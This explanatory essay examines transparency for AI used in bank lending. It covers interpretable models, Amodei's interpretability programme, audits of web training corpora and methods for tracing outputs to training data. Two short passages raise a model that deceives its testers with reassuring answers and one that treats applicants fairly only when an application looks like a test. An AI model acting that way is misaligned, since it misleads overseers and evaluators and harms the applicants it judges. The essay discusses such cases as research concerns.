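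Rudin argues that simple models are not necessarily less accurate than complex ones, though many people assume they are. When data are structured, with meaningful columns such as income and debt, simple models often do about as well. They may even be more accurate, because analysts who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin also argues that explanations added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether it is wrong about theirs. Even an explanation that predicts every result correctly may give the wrong reason. If age and criminal record are correlated with race, "because this person is black" could match the predictions of a model that never used race.

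Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin does not think it is generally enough to tell a rejected applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, although the EU Court of Justice has suggested that something similar might satisfy the GDPR. Such a statement would not help a loan officer decide how much weight to give to facts outside the database, such as the offer of a better job.

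This argument is strong for the bank's table of past loans but much weaker for writing letters to applicants. No readable model writes as well as a large language model, so Rudin's proposed rule would not forbid using a large language model for the letters.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies will keep building large models, and he wants researchers to learn how these models work internally. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not design the mechanisms that result. Unless developers understand these mechanisms, they cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

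Amodei thinks testing is not enough, because a model capable of deception might give reassuring answers. He compares relying on such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. Researchers have begun to identify concepts and computational steps inside models, and Amodei hopes this work will lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, while Amodei was willing to bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He opposes making scans compulsory while the methods are so new, but supports requiring companies to disclose how they use those methods.

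Rudin would tell the bank to use a readable scorecard. Amodei notes that laws requiring explanations already keep opaque models out of some mortgage assessments, but he expects better interpretability to open up such uses. Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards applies only partly to scans, because a scan is meant to describe the computation itself, not just imitate its results. An incomplete scan could still miss the step that led to a refusal. Anthropic had found about 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

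### Test what the model does

People already rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has been a standard mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Convincing explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

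Some medical ethicists use this history to argue against a general requirement for explainable AI. Where doctors have only patchy knowledge of causes, careful trials are better evidence that a treatment works than a plausible account of why it should. The same goes for diagnostic systems. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because doctors could understand it would miss diseases it could have caught. Doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. On this view, regulators should approve each system for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would first have to compare the system with ordinary care in trials, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after approval.

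Supporters of interpretability often cite a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have put these patients in danger. Supporters of interpretability say this shows why doctors need to see inside a model. Supporters of testing reply that the network predicted deaths under existing care correctly, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. They add that doctors can mistake a correlation for a cause when they read a model.

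Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post from a US law firm, compares models with human decision-makers. A loan officer can give the main reasons for a refusal, but probably cannot say exactly how much each one counted or whether a gloomy view of the economy played a part. US credit law requires only the specific reasons. Debevoise concludes that companies can already explain most decisions made with generative AI as well as people expect human decisions to be explained, though it does not recommend using AI alone to make hiring decisions.

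This comparison works only if the company can identify the main reasons. Debevoise warns that a language model's account of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate, yet its example of a résumé-scoring tool assumes the tool can identify the two factors that mattered most. A bank would have to find those factors another way, such as by rerunning altered applications.

Testing also works best for a defined task. A bank can test a loan-sorting system on thousands of applications, but nobody can test a general-purpose assistant on everything its users might ask. Whether a person checks the result also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

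### Which views fit together

Developers can know their training data and also use an overlay. Bender and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might help models keep up with changing social views if developers choose the new data thoughtfully and check the results. Washington lists fine-tuning and "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training from written principles, among possible improvements. The two approaches conflict over how large the training corpus should be. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that their small dataset worked because GPT-3's corpus was so broad, and a developer that collected only what it could document might leave an overlay with less to draw on.

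Developers can also combine overlays with interpretability and testing. Anthropic says it uses evaluations and interpretability tools alongside its constitution, partly because training methods that work now may fail on more capable models. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, retraining it to correct a fault, and scanning it again to check whether the retraining worked.

Rudin would forbid an opaque model only when a readable one performs equally well, so a hospital that followed the rule would lose no accuracy. This position conflicts with the argument for testing only when the opaque model is better, and in 2018 Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes use that required an opaque model.

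Amodei's objection to testing matters more for some faults than for others. A bank that reruns applications with changed names can detect sex bias without relying on anything the model generates about itself. The same test would miss bias in a model that treats applicants fairly only when the application looks like a test.

A bank could adopt something from each view. It could use a readable scorecard to decide on loans and a language model only to write the letters to customers. It could choose a supplier that documents its training data, set written rules for the letters and test a large sample before sending any.

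### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much of an explanation a bank owes a refused applicant, or how many missed diagnoses are an acceptable price for a system that doctors can follow. Evidence cannot settle these, but it can help to answer five other questions:

1. Can anyone know what is in a corpus of trillions of tokens? If automatic tools can document such a corpus well, the rule proposed by Bender and colleagues would no longer require a much smaller one.
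2. Can anyone trace an output to the training data behind it? If not, even a fully documented corpus would reveal little about why a model refused a particular loan.
3. Does an overlay remove bias or hide it? If fine-tuning removes only explicit bias, a model's answers could improve while its loan decisions stayed as unfair as before.
4. Is it better to change the corpus than to correct the model afterwards? Careful selection might keep prejudices out from the start, but crude filters can also remove what marginalised people write about themselves.
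5. Does scale cost interpretability? Rudin's case against a general trade-off rests mainly on structured data, and large language models may be different. Amodei's plan depends on interpretability methods catching up with models that keep getting more capable.

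## Whether anyone can know what is in the training corpus

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. No one could read a corpus that large, so what people can know about it depends on the records developers keep while building it and on what software can count or find in it afterwards.

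### How a web page becomes training data

Suppose a woman asks on a debt-advice forum why a bank refused her a loan. One member replies with a sarcastic remark about women and shopping. Another quotes the remark to rebut it, and a moderator later deletes the original. The page loses information about its origin at almost every step on its way into a corpus.

The first step is the crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved more than 250 billion pages since 2007. Its files give each page's address and the date of the crawler's visit, but they don't reliably show who wrote a forum post or whether a moderator later deleted it. Mozilla explains that Common Crawl leaves hate speech in because researchers who study hate speech may need it.

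Software then extracts the text and throws away the page's code and layout. On the forum, the layout showed which words were quoted. The extracted text may contain the insult twice, with nothing to show that the second writer disagreed with it.

Next, a language detector scores each page. For *Dolma*, an open English corpus of 3 trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) kept pages that scored at least 0.5 for English, which removed 61.7% of the data. A thread that switched between English and Spanish could score above or below that threshold. Multilingual corpora keep more languages, but the quality of their text varies by language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that mC4 covers 101 languages and that its text in the smaller ones is much noisier than its English text.

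Quality filters come next. Some are simple rules, such as the one Dolma's builders used to drop paragraphs that did not end in punctuation. It marked about 23% of the characters for removal, and it would delete a hastily typed rebuttal that lacked a final period. Other filters are classifiers, programs that score how closely a page resembles text somebody has chosen as good. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the web pages in the corpus for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, as the 10% that scored highest. Soldaini and colleagues concede that the criteria behind such filters are "inherently ideological". The finished corpus holds only the pages that passed, so a reader cannot tell from it what kinds of page failed.

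Blocklists remove pages that contain a banned word or come from a banned address. If anyone in the forum thread swore, a word list could delete the whole page, including the question and the rebuttal. Dolma's builders instead scored each sentence for hate and sexual content and removed those above a threshold, which might leave the rebuttal without the insult it answers. Some filters now use language models. To remove private documents from Olmo 3's collection of PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 look for personal information on the first page of each. They kept types of document meant for the public, such as research papers, and dropped 4.9% of the collection.

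Deduplication removes repeated text. Dolma's first pass deleted about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and menus, and together with language detection it cut the crawl from 175 terabytes to 28. If twenty sites had copied the forum thread and one copy survived, the corpus would no longer show how widely the thread had spread. Even a public record of this step can be ambiguous. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that the files of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, mark some repeated passages for removal but include no instructions for applying the marks. Its team left the passages in. The marks appear in 14.3% of the web documents, so two teams that both train on "Dolma 3" may use different text.

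Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predicted test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. They also repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. A count of documents in the source pool is therefore a poor guide to what the model was trained on. They chose the proportions based on predicted test results, and nobody had to consider how the choice would affect the portrayal of any group.

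The last step is to add synthetic text, which other models have written or rewritten. More than 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining stage came from sources that the team labels synthetic. If a model turned the forum thread into a quiz question about credit, the question would not show who had said what. Some of the synthetic text came from Google's Gemini, whose own training corpus is secret. So even a corpus that anyone can download may contain text whose origins only another company could check.

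### What a sample can find

A random sample is enough to measure common features of a corpus, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose one document in a million contains some harmful material, such as instructions for a poison. Dolma has about 4.4 billion documents, so it would contain about 4,400 of these. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

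If one document in a million is harmful, an auditor would need a random sample of about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample would contain three harmful documents on average. That is too many documents for people to read, so a classifier would have to check them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms along with the roughly three real cases.

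Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, compared auditing a sample of a corpus with auditing all of it. Their software extracts the most frequent strings of characters, and a language model then uses web search results to sort them into categories such as gambling or adult content. On a sample of 0.25%, the process ran 148 times faster than on the full corpus, and its estimates for the categories were off by about 4%. But it found only 77% of the strings that were found in the full corpus.

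Searching the whole corpus avoids this problem if the auditor knows what to look for. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built counting and search tools and applied them to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. One machine with 224 processors could do the counting. Zhang and colleagues cite a larger job that took 99 days to index 83 terabytes on a machine with 128 processor cores. This is expensive for a volunteer but not for a developer, given that training the main Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips.

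### What audits have found

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was an early audit of a web-scale corpus. It covered C4, which Google researchers had made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and examined where the corpus's 365 million documents came from, what they contained and what the filters had removed. The largest single source was Google's patent site. Over a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States, although many websites use servers abroad.

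Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a bias in a model trained partly on C4, which tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The team says it found a correlation and did not establish that the text caused the model's bias. But the analysis shows that an auditor with access to a corpus can measure an association scattered across millions of sentences.

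The best-known finding concerns C4's blocklist, a list of "bad" words originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Bender and colleagues had suspected that the blocklist removed text by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, and estimated each document's dialect using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

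| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to trigger removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

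However, the blocklist cannot explain most of the scarcity of African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rate implies that it made up only about 0.1% before the blocklist was applied. The crawl and the other filters must account for much of the rest, unless a dialect model trained on tweets often fails to recognise the dialect on web pages. Soldaini and colleagues replaced word lists with classifiers, but this may not solve the problem either. They acknowledge that existing methods of detecting toxic text discriminate against minority groups.

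In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger collection is also more hateful. They compared two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which is about five times as large. They ran a classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive language on 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files. It flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger. The difference is too big to be chance, but size may not have caused it, because the makers of the larger collection had also relaxed the rule on how well a caption must match its image. The audit also relied on a single classifier, and the team knew of no research on how it performs on different varieties of English.

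The study also shows the danger of extrapolating. An auditor who had examined only the smaller collection would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged captions in the larger one, but the sample from the larger one indicated at least 7.9 million.

Elazar and colleagues ran the same sixteen analyses on all ten corpora, which allowed them to compare the results. About half of the documents in RedPajama, which copies the data recipe for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. RedPajama also contained every question from one widely used reasoning test, so a model trained on it could have memorised the answers. The team estimated that the English portion of mC4 contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, 92 of the email addresses and 66 of the phone numbers were real. Only 7% of the apparent phone numbers in LAION's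 captions were real.

Figures for toxic text vary even more. A classifier marked between 1% and 16.5% of documents in Elazar and colleagues' ten corpora as toxic, while *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites earlier estimates that 2–6% of Common Crawl's pages contain hate speech. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different texts, definitions and classifiers.

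In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers had warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they supplied a tool that blurs faces. From a random sample of 12.8 million images, Hong and colleagues estimated that the full set contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés and at least 100 million faces that the tool missed. The résumés amount to about one image in 94,000, so a sample of 10,000 would probably have included none.

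Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the Chinese text in 11 open corpora. Spam, pornography, gambling and similar material made up 0.5% of the strings they counted in the cleanest corpus and 83% in the dirtiest, OSCAR. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that OSCAR's makers had checked pages against a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses. In Common Crawl, the share was 35% in the 2021 snapshot, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. These figures do not mean that 80% of pages were polluted, because the team counted only strings of at least three Chinese characters and most Chinese words are shorter. The share changed so much between snapshots that an audit of one year's crawl soon goes out of date. About 96% of the polluted strings appeared in only one of the 11 corpora, so a blocklist made for one would miss most of those in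 another.

### Corpora that anyone can inspect

All these audits depended on public data. Some developers argue that everyone could publish their training data, and have published large corpora themselves. Soldaini and colleagues released Dolma along with the software that made it. Ettinger and colleagues released the 9-trillion-token pool behind Olmo 3 and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens they selected from it. According to *SwaFlow*, 76% of the mix comes from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia. *Common Corpus* (2025) offers about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) goes further and leaves out Common Crawl and Reddit, which is meant to reduce harmful bias.

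Developers continue to release models of this kind. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, with documented training data in more than 1,000 languages, reached version 1.5 in October 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), a European consortium released Prelude 9B in December with the data for its main training phase, and the data for the final phase is still to come.

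Most models described as "open" do not come with their data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers of closed models usually do not disclose even the size of their corpora, so the best available comparison is with open-weight models. *Olmo Hybrid* gives these results for small base models:

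| Model | Training tokens | Is the data public? | Maths score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | Yes | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 6 trillion | No | 68.5 | 30.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 25 trillion | Much of it | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 trillion | No | 67.2 | 46.2 |

Larger open-data models perform closer to competing models. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on a standard mathematics test, above the 95.4 scored by Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, but it trails Qwen 3 on difficult science questions, 57.5 to 67.3.

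Open-data models are much further behind the best closed ones. Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, about eight months before the Olmo model that roughly matched it, and much stronger open-weight models have followed. By Mozilla's estimate, those models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in September 2026. The reason open-data models lag may be computing power rather than secrecy about data. Qwen 3 8B took almost seven times as much computing to train as Olmo 3 7B, and a developer with more money could use as much to train on a public corpus.

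Openness does discourage developers from including legally risky text, though. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection of books used to train Meta's Llama, because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits. A developer that keeps its corpus secret can more easily include such text, which gives it more training data and a reason not to disclose the corpus.

### Too large, undisclosed or never recorded

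The audits show that the size of a web corpus prevents people from answering only some questions about it. Developers sometimes suggest that nobody can describe such a corpus because it is so large.

| Question about a corpus | Main obstacle | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which websites supplied most of the text? | Secrecy | Software can count every address |
| Does it contain a particular article? | Secrecy | An index can find the text |
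| How much of it is duplicated? | Secrecy | Software can compare every document |
| What share of it demeans women? | Size, and disagreement over definitions | Classifiers must do the reading, and their results differ |
| Does it contain rare harmful material that nobody has thought to look for? | Size | Samples miss it, and a search needs a query |
| Who wrote a forum post, and were they joking? | Missing records | The crawl did not save this information |

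When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders have tried to infer what is in it by testing whether a model behaves as if it has seen a given text. Researchers can only check such a method on models whose training data is known, so *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tested its own on 11 base models trained on public corpora, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Good results on these models are weak evidence that the method would work on a much larger commercial model. A developer could find out whether a text was in the training data by searching its own files.

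A bank could reasonably ask the supplier of its language model how many documents in the corpus mention women and credit together, and request a random sample of a few hundred to read. The supplier could answer from an index without publishing the corpus. It could not reconstruct who wrote those documents or what the filters removed unless it had kept the discarded pages and a log of each decision. Bender and colleagues' demand that developers document data as they collect it is strongest here, because a later audit cannot recover information that the developer did not save.

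## Whether an output can be traced to training data

A bank could use its supplier's index to count the training documents that mention women and credit together, and still not know whether any of them affected the model's decisions. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Some search the training data for text that matches the output, which is fast but shows only that the texts are similar. Others estimate how the model would have behaved without a given document, which comes closer to identifying a cause but takes far more computation.

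### Matching the words of an answer

Suppose an assistant attributes a woman's loan refusal to "a habit of impulsive spending on clothes". OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, can show whether such a phrase appears in the training data of the institute's OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

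The tool is fast because the team sorted the corpus in advance. They treated the text from each position onwards as a separate entry and put the entries in dictionary order. To look up a passage, the software finds where it would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries always shares the longest opening with the passage, so a single lookup shows how much of the passage, from its first word, occurs anywhere in the corpus.

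A trace has five steps:

1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match may not run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To judge rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens, so long matches with unusual words rank highest.
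3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each match.
4. It merges matches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that counts the words a document shares with the conversation and gives rare words more weight.

If a model gives a date for Seattle's Space Needle, a tracing tool lets the user open the web pages that contain the same sentence and judge whether to trust them. The tool also found one line of a calculation that a model had used to solve a competition maths problem, word for word, in data from the later training stages.

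Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the listed documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. A model might have generated a common phrase without having been trained on any of them. The documents that did influence the output may also share no wording with it. For example, a model could learn to link women with impulsive spending from thousands of jokes, none of which contains the phrase it later generates.

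Exact matching can miss copies with small changes. Programmers and models often reuse code with the variables renamed. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search tool to find such code. It first finds the 100 snippets most similar to the generated code, then compares them in detail. They add that even a close match does not prove that the model memorised the source.

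Text matching does little to explain the decision the applicant cares about. If the model outputs only the word "refuse", millions of training documents probably contain that word, and listing them would not explain why the model produced it.

### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions come from statistics, where researchers have used them since the 1970s to estimate how a result would change if one data point had been absent. For a language model, the exact way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two. Nobody could retrain a large model once for each of billions of documents. An influence function estimates the difference from the finished model:

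I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training document, and q is the query, meaning a prompt together with the answer the model gave.
- L is the loss, the penalty for poor predictions.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss on that document would rise if the parameter increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the query.
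- H, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table, and ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. At the end of training, in theory, the pulls of all the documents on the parameters balance. Removing one document, z, from the n documents upsets this balance and moves the parameters by roughly H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the loss on the query. Researchers usually drop the n because it is the same for every document. A positive score means the loss on the query would have been higher without z, so z made the model's answer more likely.

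A model with two parameters shows why H matters. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 3). If the training loss curves equally in both directions, H is the identity matrix and has no effect. A then scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and B scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so B looks more influential. Now suppose the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter, so that H has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of H divides its second number by 10, so A still scores 2, but B scores only 0.3. B scores lower because the rest of the training data strongly constrains the second parameter, so removing B would barely change it.

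For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store it, let alone invert it, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler:

- Gradient similarity, in versions such as Grad-Dot, treats H as the identity matrix. In the example above, this would give the wrong ranking if the true curvature were 1 and 10.
- EK-FAC and the simpler K-FAC handle each layer of the model separately, and replace each layer's part of H with a product of two much smaller tables. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.
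- TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient at random, in TrackStar's case from billions of numbers to about 65,000, and estimate the curvature from the compressed versions.

The approximation of H is one source of error. Another is the formula's assumption that training continued until the loss could fall no further, which developers of large models rarely attempt. A different family of methods avoids this assumption by following the training run step by step. But Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods assume a simpler training algorithm than the one most developers use. They corrected the mismatch and compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving each example out. In the best case for GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. In the worst case for a small Llama model, it rose from 0.16 to only 0.28,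 which is too weak to trace an output to any particular document.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to approximation errors, but also to the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, even a perfect estimate of H would not fully solve the problem.

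### What influential documents look like

Grosse and colleagues found that as models grow, the training documents that most influence an answer are more likely to be related to it in theme and to share less of its wording. They also found that influence falls almost to zero when key phrases appear in the opposite order. A page that mentions overspending before a refused loan might therefore have almost no measured influence on an answer that mentions the loan first.

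In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and solve simple maths problems. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining itself, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

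For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For maths problems, they almost never contained the answer, even when it was in the sample. Instead, they tended to show how to solve such problems, often with formulas or code, and a document that helped with one calculation usually helped with others of the same type.

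A loan decision probably resembles the maths problems more than the factual questions, because the model applies a general pattern to an application it has never seen. The documents that most influence the decision may show how people judge borrowers without mentioning anyone like the applicant.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method for tracing a model's outputs to passages anywhere in its training corpus. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, the web corpus filtered with a "bad words" blocklist, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. TrackStar was worse than the keyword-search method BM25 at finding passages that state the fact, but better at finding passages that affect the answer. To measure this effect, the team trained the finished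 model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Many of the influential passages reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits the question, without stating the fact. As the models and their training data grew, more of the influential passages also stated the fact.

Keyword search often scores best in these comparisons, partly because of how researchers define the right answer. If they define it as a document that states the fact, a document containing the fact's words is a very good guess. But keyword search methods such as BM25 use no information about the model, so they would return the same documents for a model that had never been trained on them.

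The number of sentences searched also affects the results. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with a score that equals 1 if the correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each correct sentence was mixed with 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Good results on a few hundred candidates are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a web corpus.

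### Tests with known answers

A high influence score is hard to check because nobody knows which documents produced a given output. Sindlinger and colleagues got around this by removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as containing a word like "himself", and training a second model on the rest. If the first model handled the property correctly and the second did not, the removed sentences must have made the difference. The researchers could then check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highest.

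The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters. The table gives results for the largest training sets, of about 5 billion tokens. The last column covers only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and shows the best of three approximations.

| Property removed | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Share of the ten most influential sentences with the property |
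|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "there are few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore", which need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Certain question structures | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Words such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 found sentences with "himself" perfectly and matched the best method on question structures, but did worse on everything else. It did worse on facts partly because the team ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct statement and an incorrect one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". This left BM25 with only the word "France" to search for.

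These comparisons also required knowing the correct answer. When the team ranked sentences by their influence on the correct statement alone, as a bank would have to do in practice, the results still held for facts but not for words such as "himself" or "anymore".

The results for facts suggest that a model's knowledge can be spread widely across its training data. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts tested. The team then removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both halves of one of these facts, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts. The search probably missed some sentences that used other names, but the model may also have inferred facts from related text. Consistent with such inference, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact.

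Most facts on the web appear in many documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this repetition affects attribution. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that an attribution method ranks among its top N.

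On the made-up functions, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. When the team added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's recall fell almost to zero even with one document per fact. BM25 did well throughout because each made-up function had a unique name.

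Part of the trouble is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse, because it gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of a related measure, the negative log-odds:

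−ln[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth as large. A model that has learned a fact well is likely to be confident about the tokens that express it, so the most relevant tokens contribute almost nothing to the score.

Yu and colleagues therefore calculated gradients with the log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using the log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tests, the combination raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for Grad-Dot.

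Using log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark, where the team removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% when the documents were ranked with standard TRAK and by 40% when they were ranked using log-odds. This is good evidence that the log-odds version finds documents that influence the model. But the main tests used fine-tuning on invented facts with one-token answers, and a method that works with 50 documents per fact may still fail when a million documents contain the same fact.

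Different methods can also produce very different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately, but there was little agreement between the different kinds. A supplier could therefore choose the method whose list best supported a claim that its model had learned from respectable sources.

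### A prejudice with no single source

Suppose a million documents contribute equally to a model's association between women and careless spending. Removing one of them would weaken the association by about a millionth. If the bank asked which document was responsible for a refusal, it would get a list of tiny, nearly equal scores, and small approximation errors would determine their order. Removing any single document from the corpus would not have changed the refusal.

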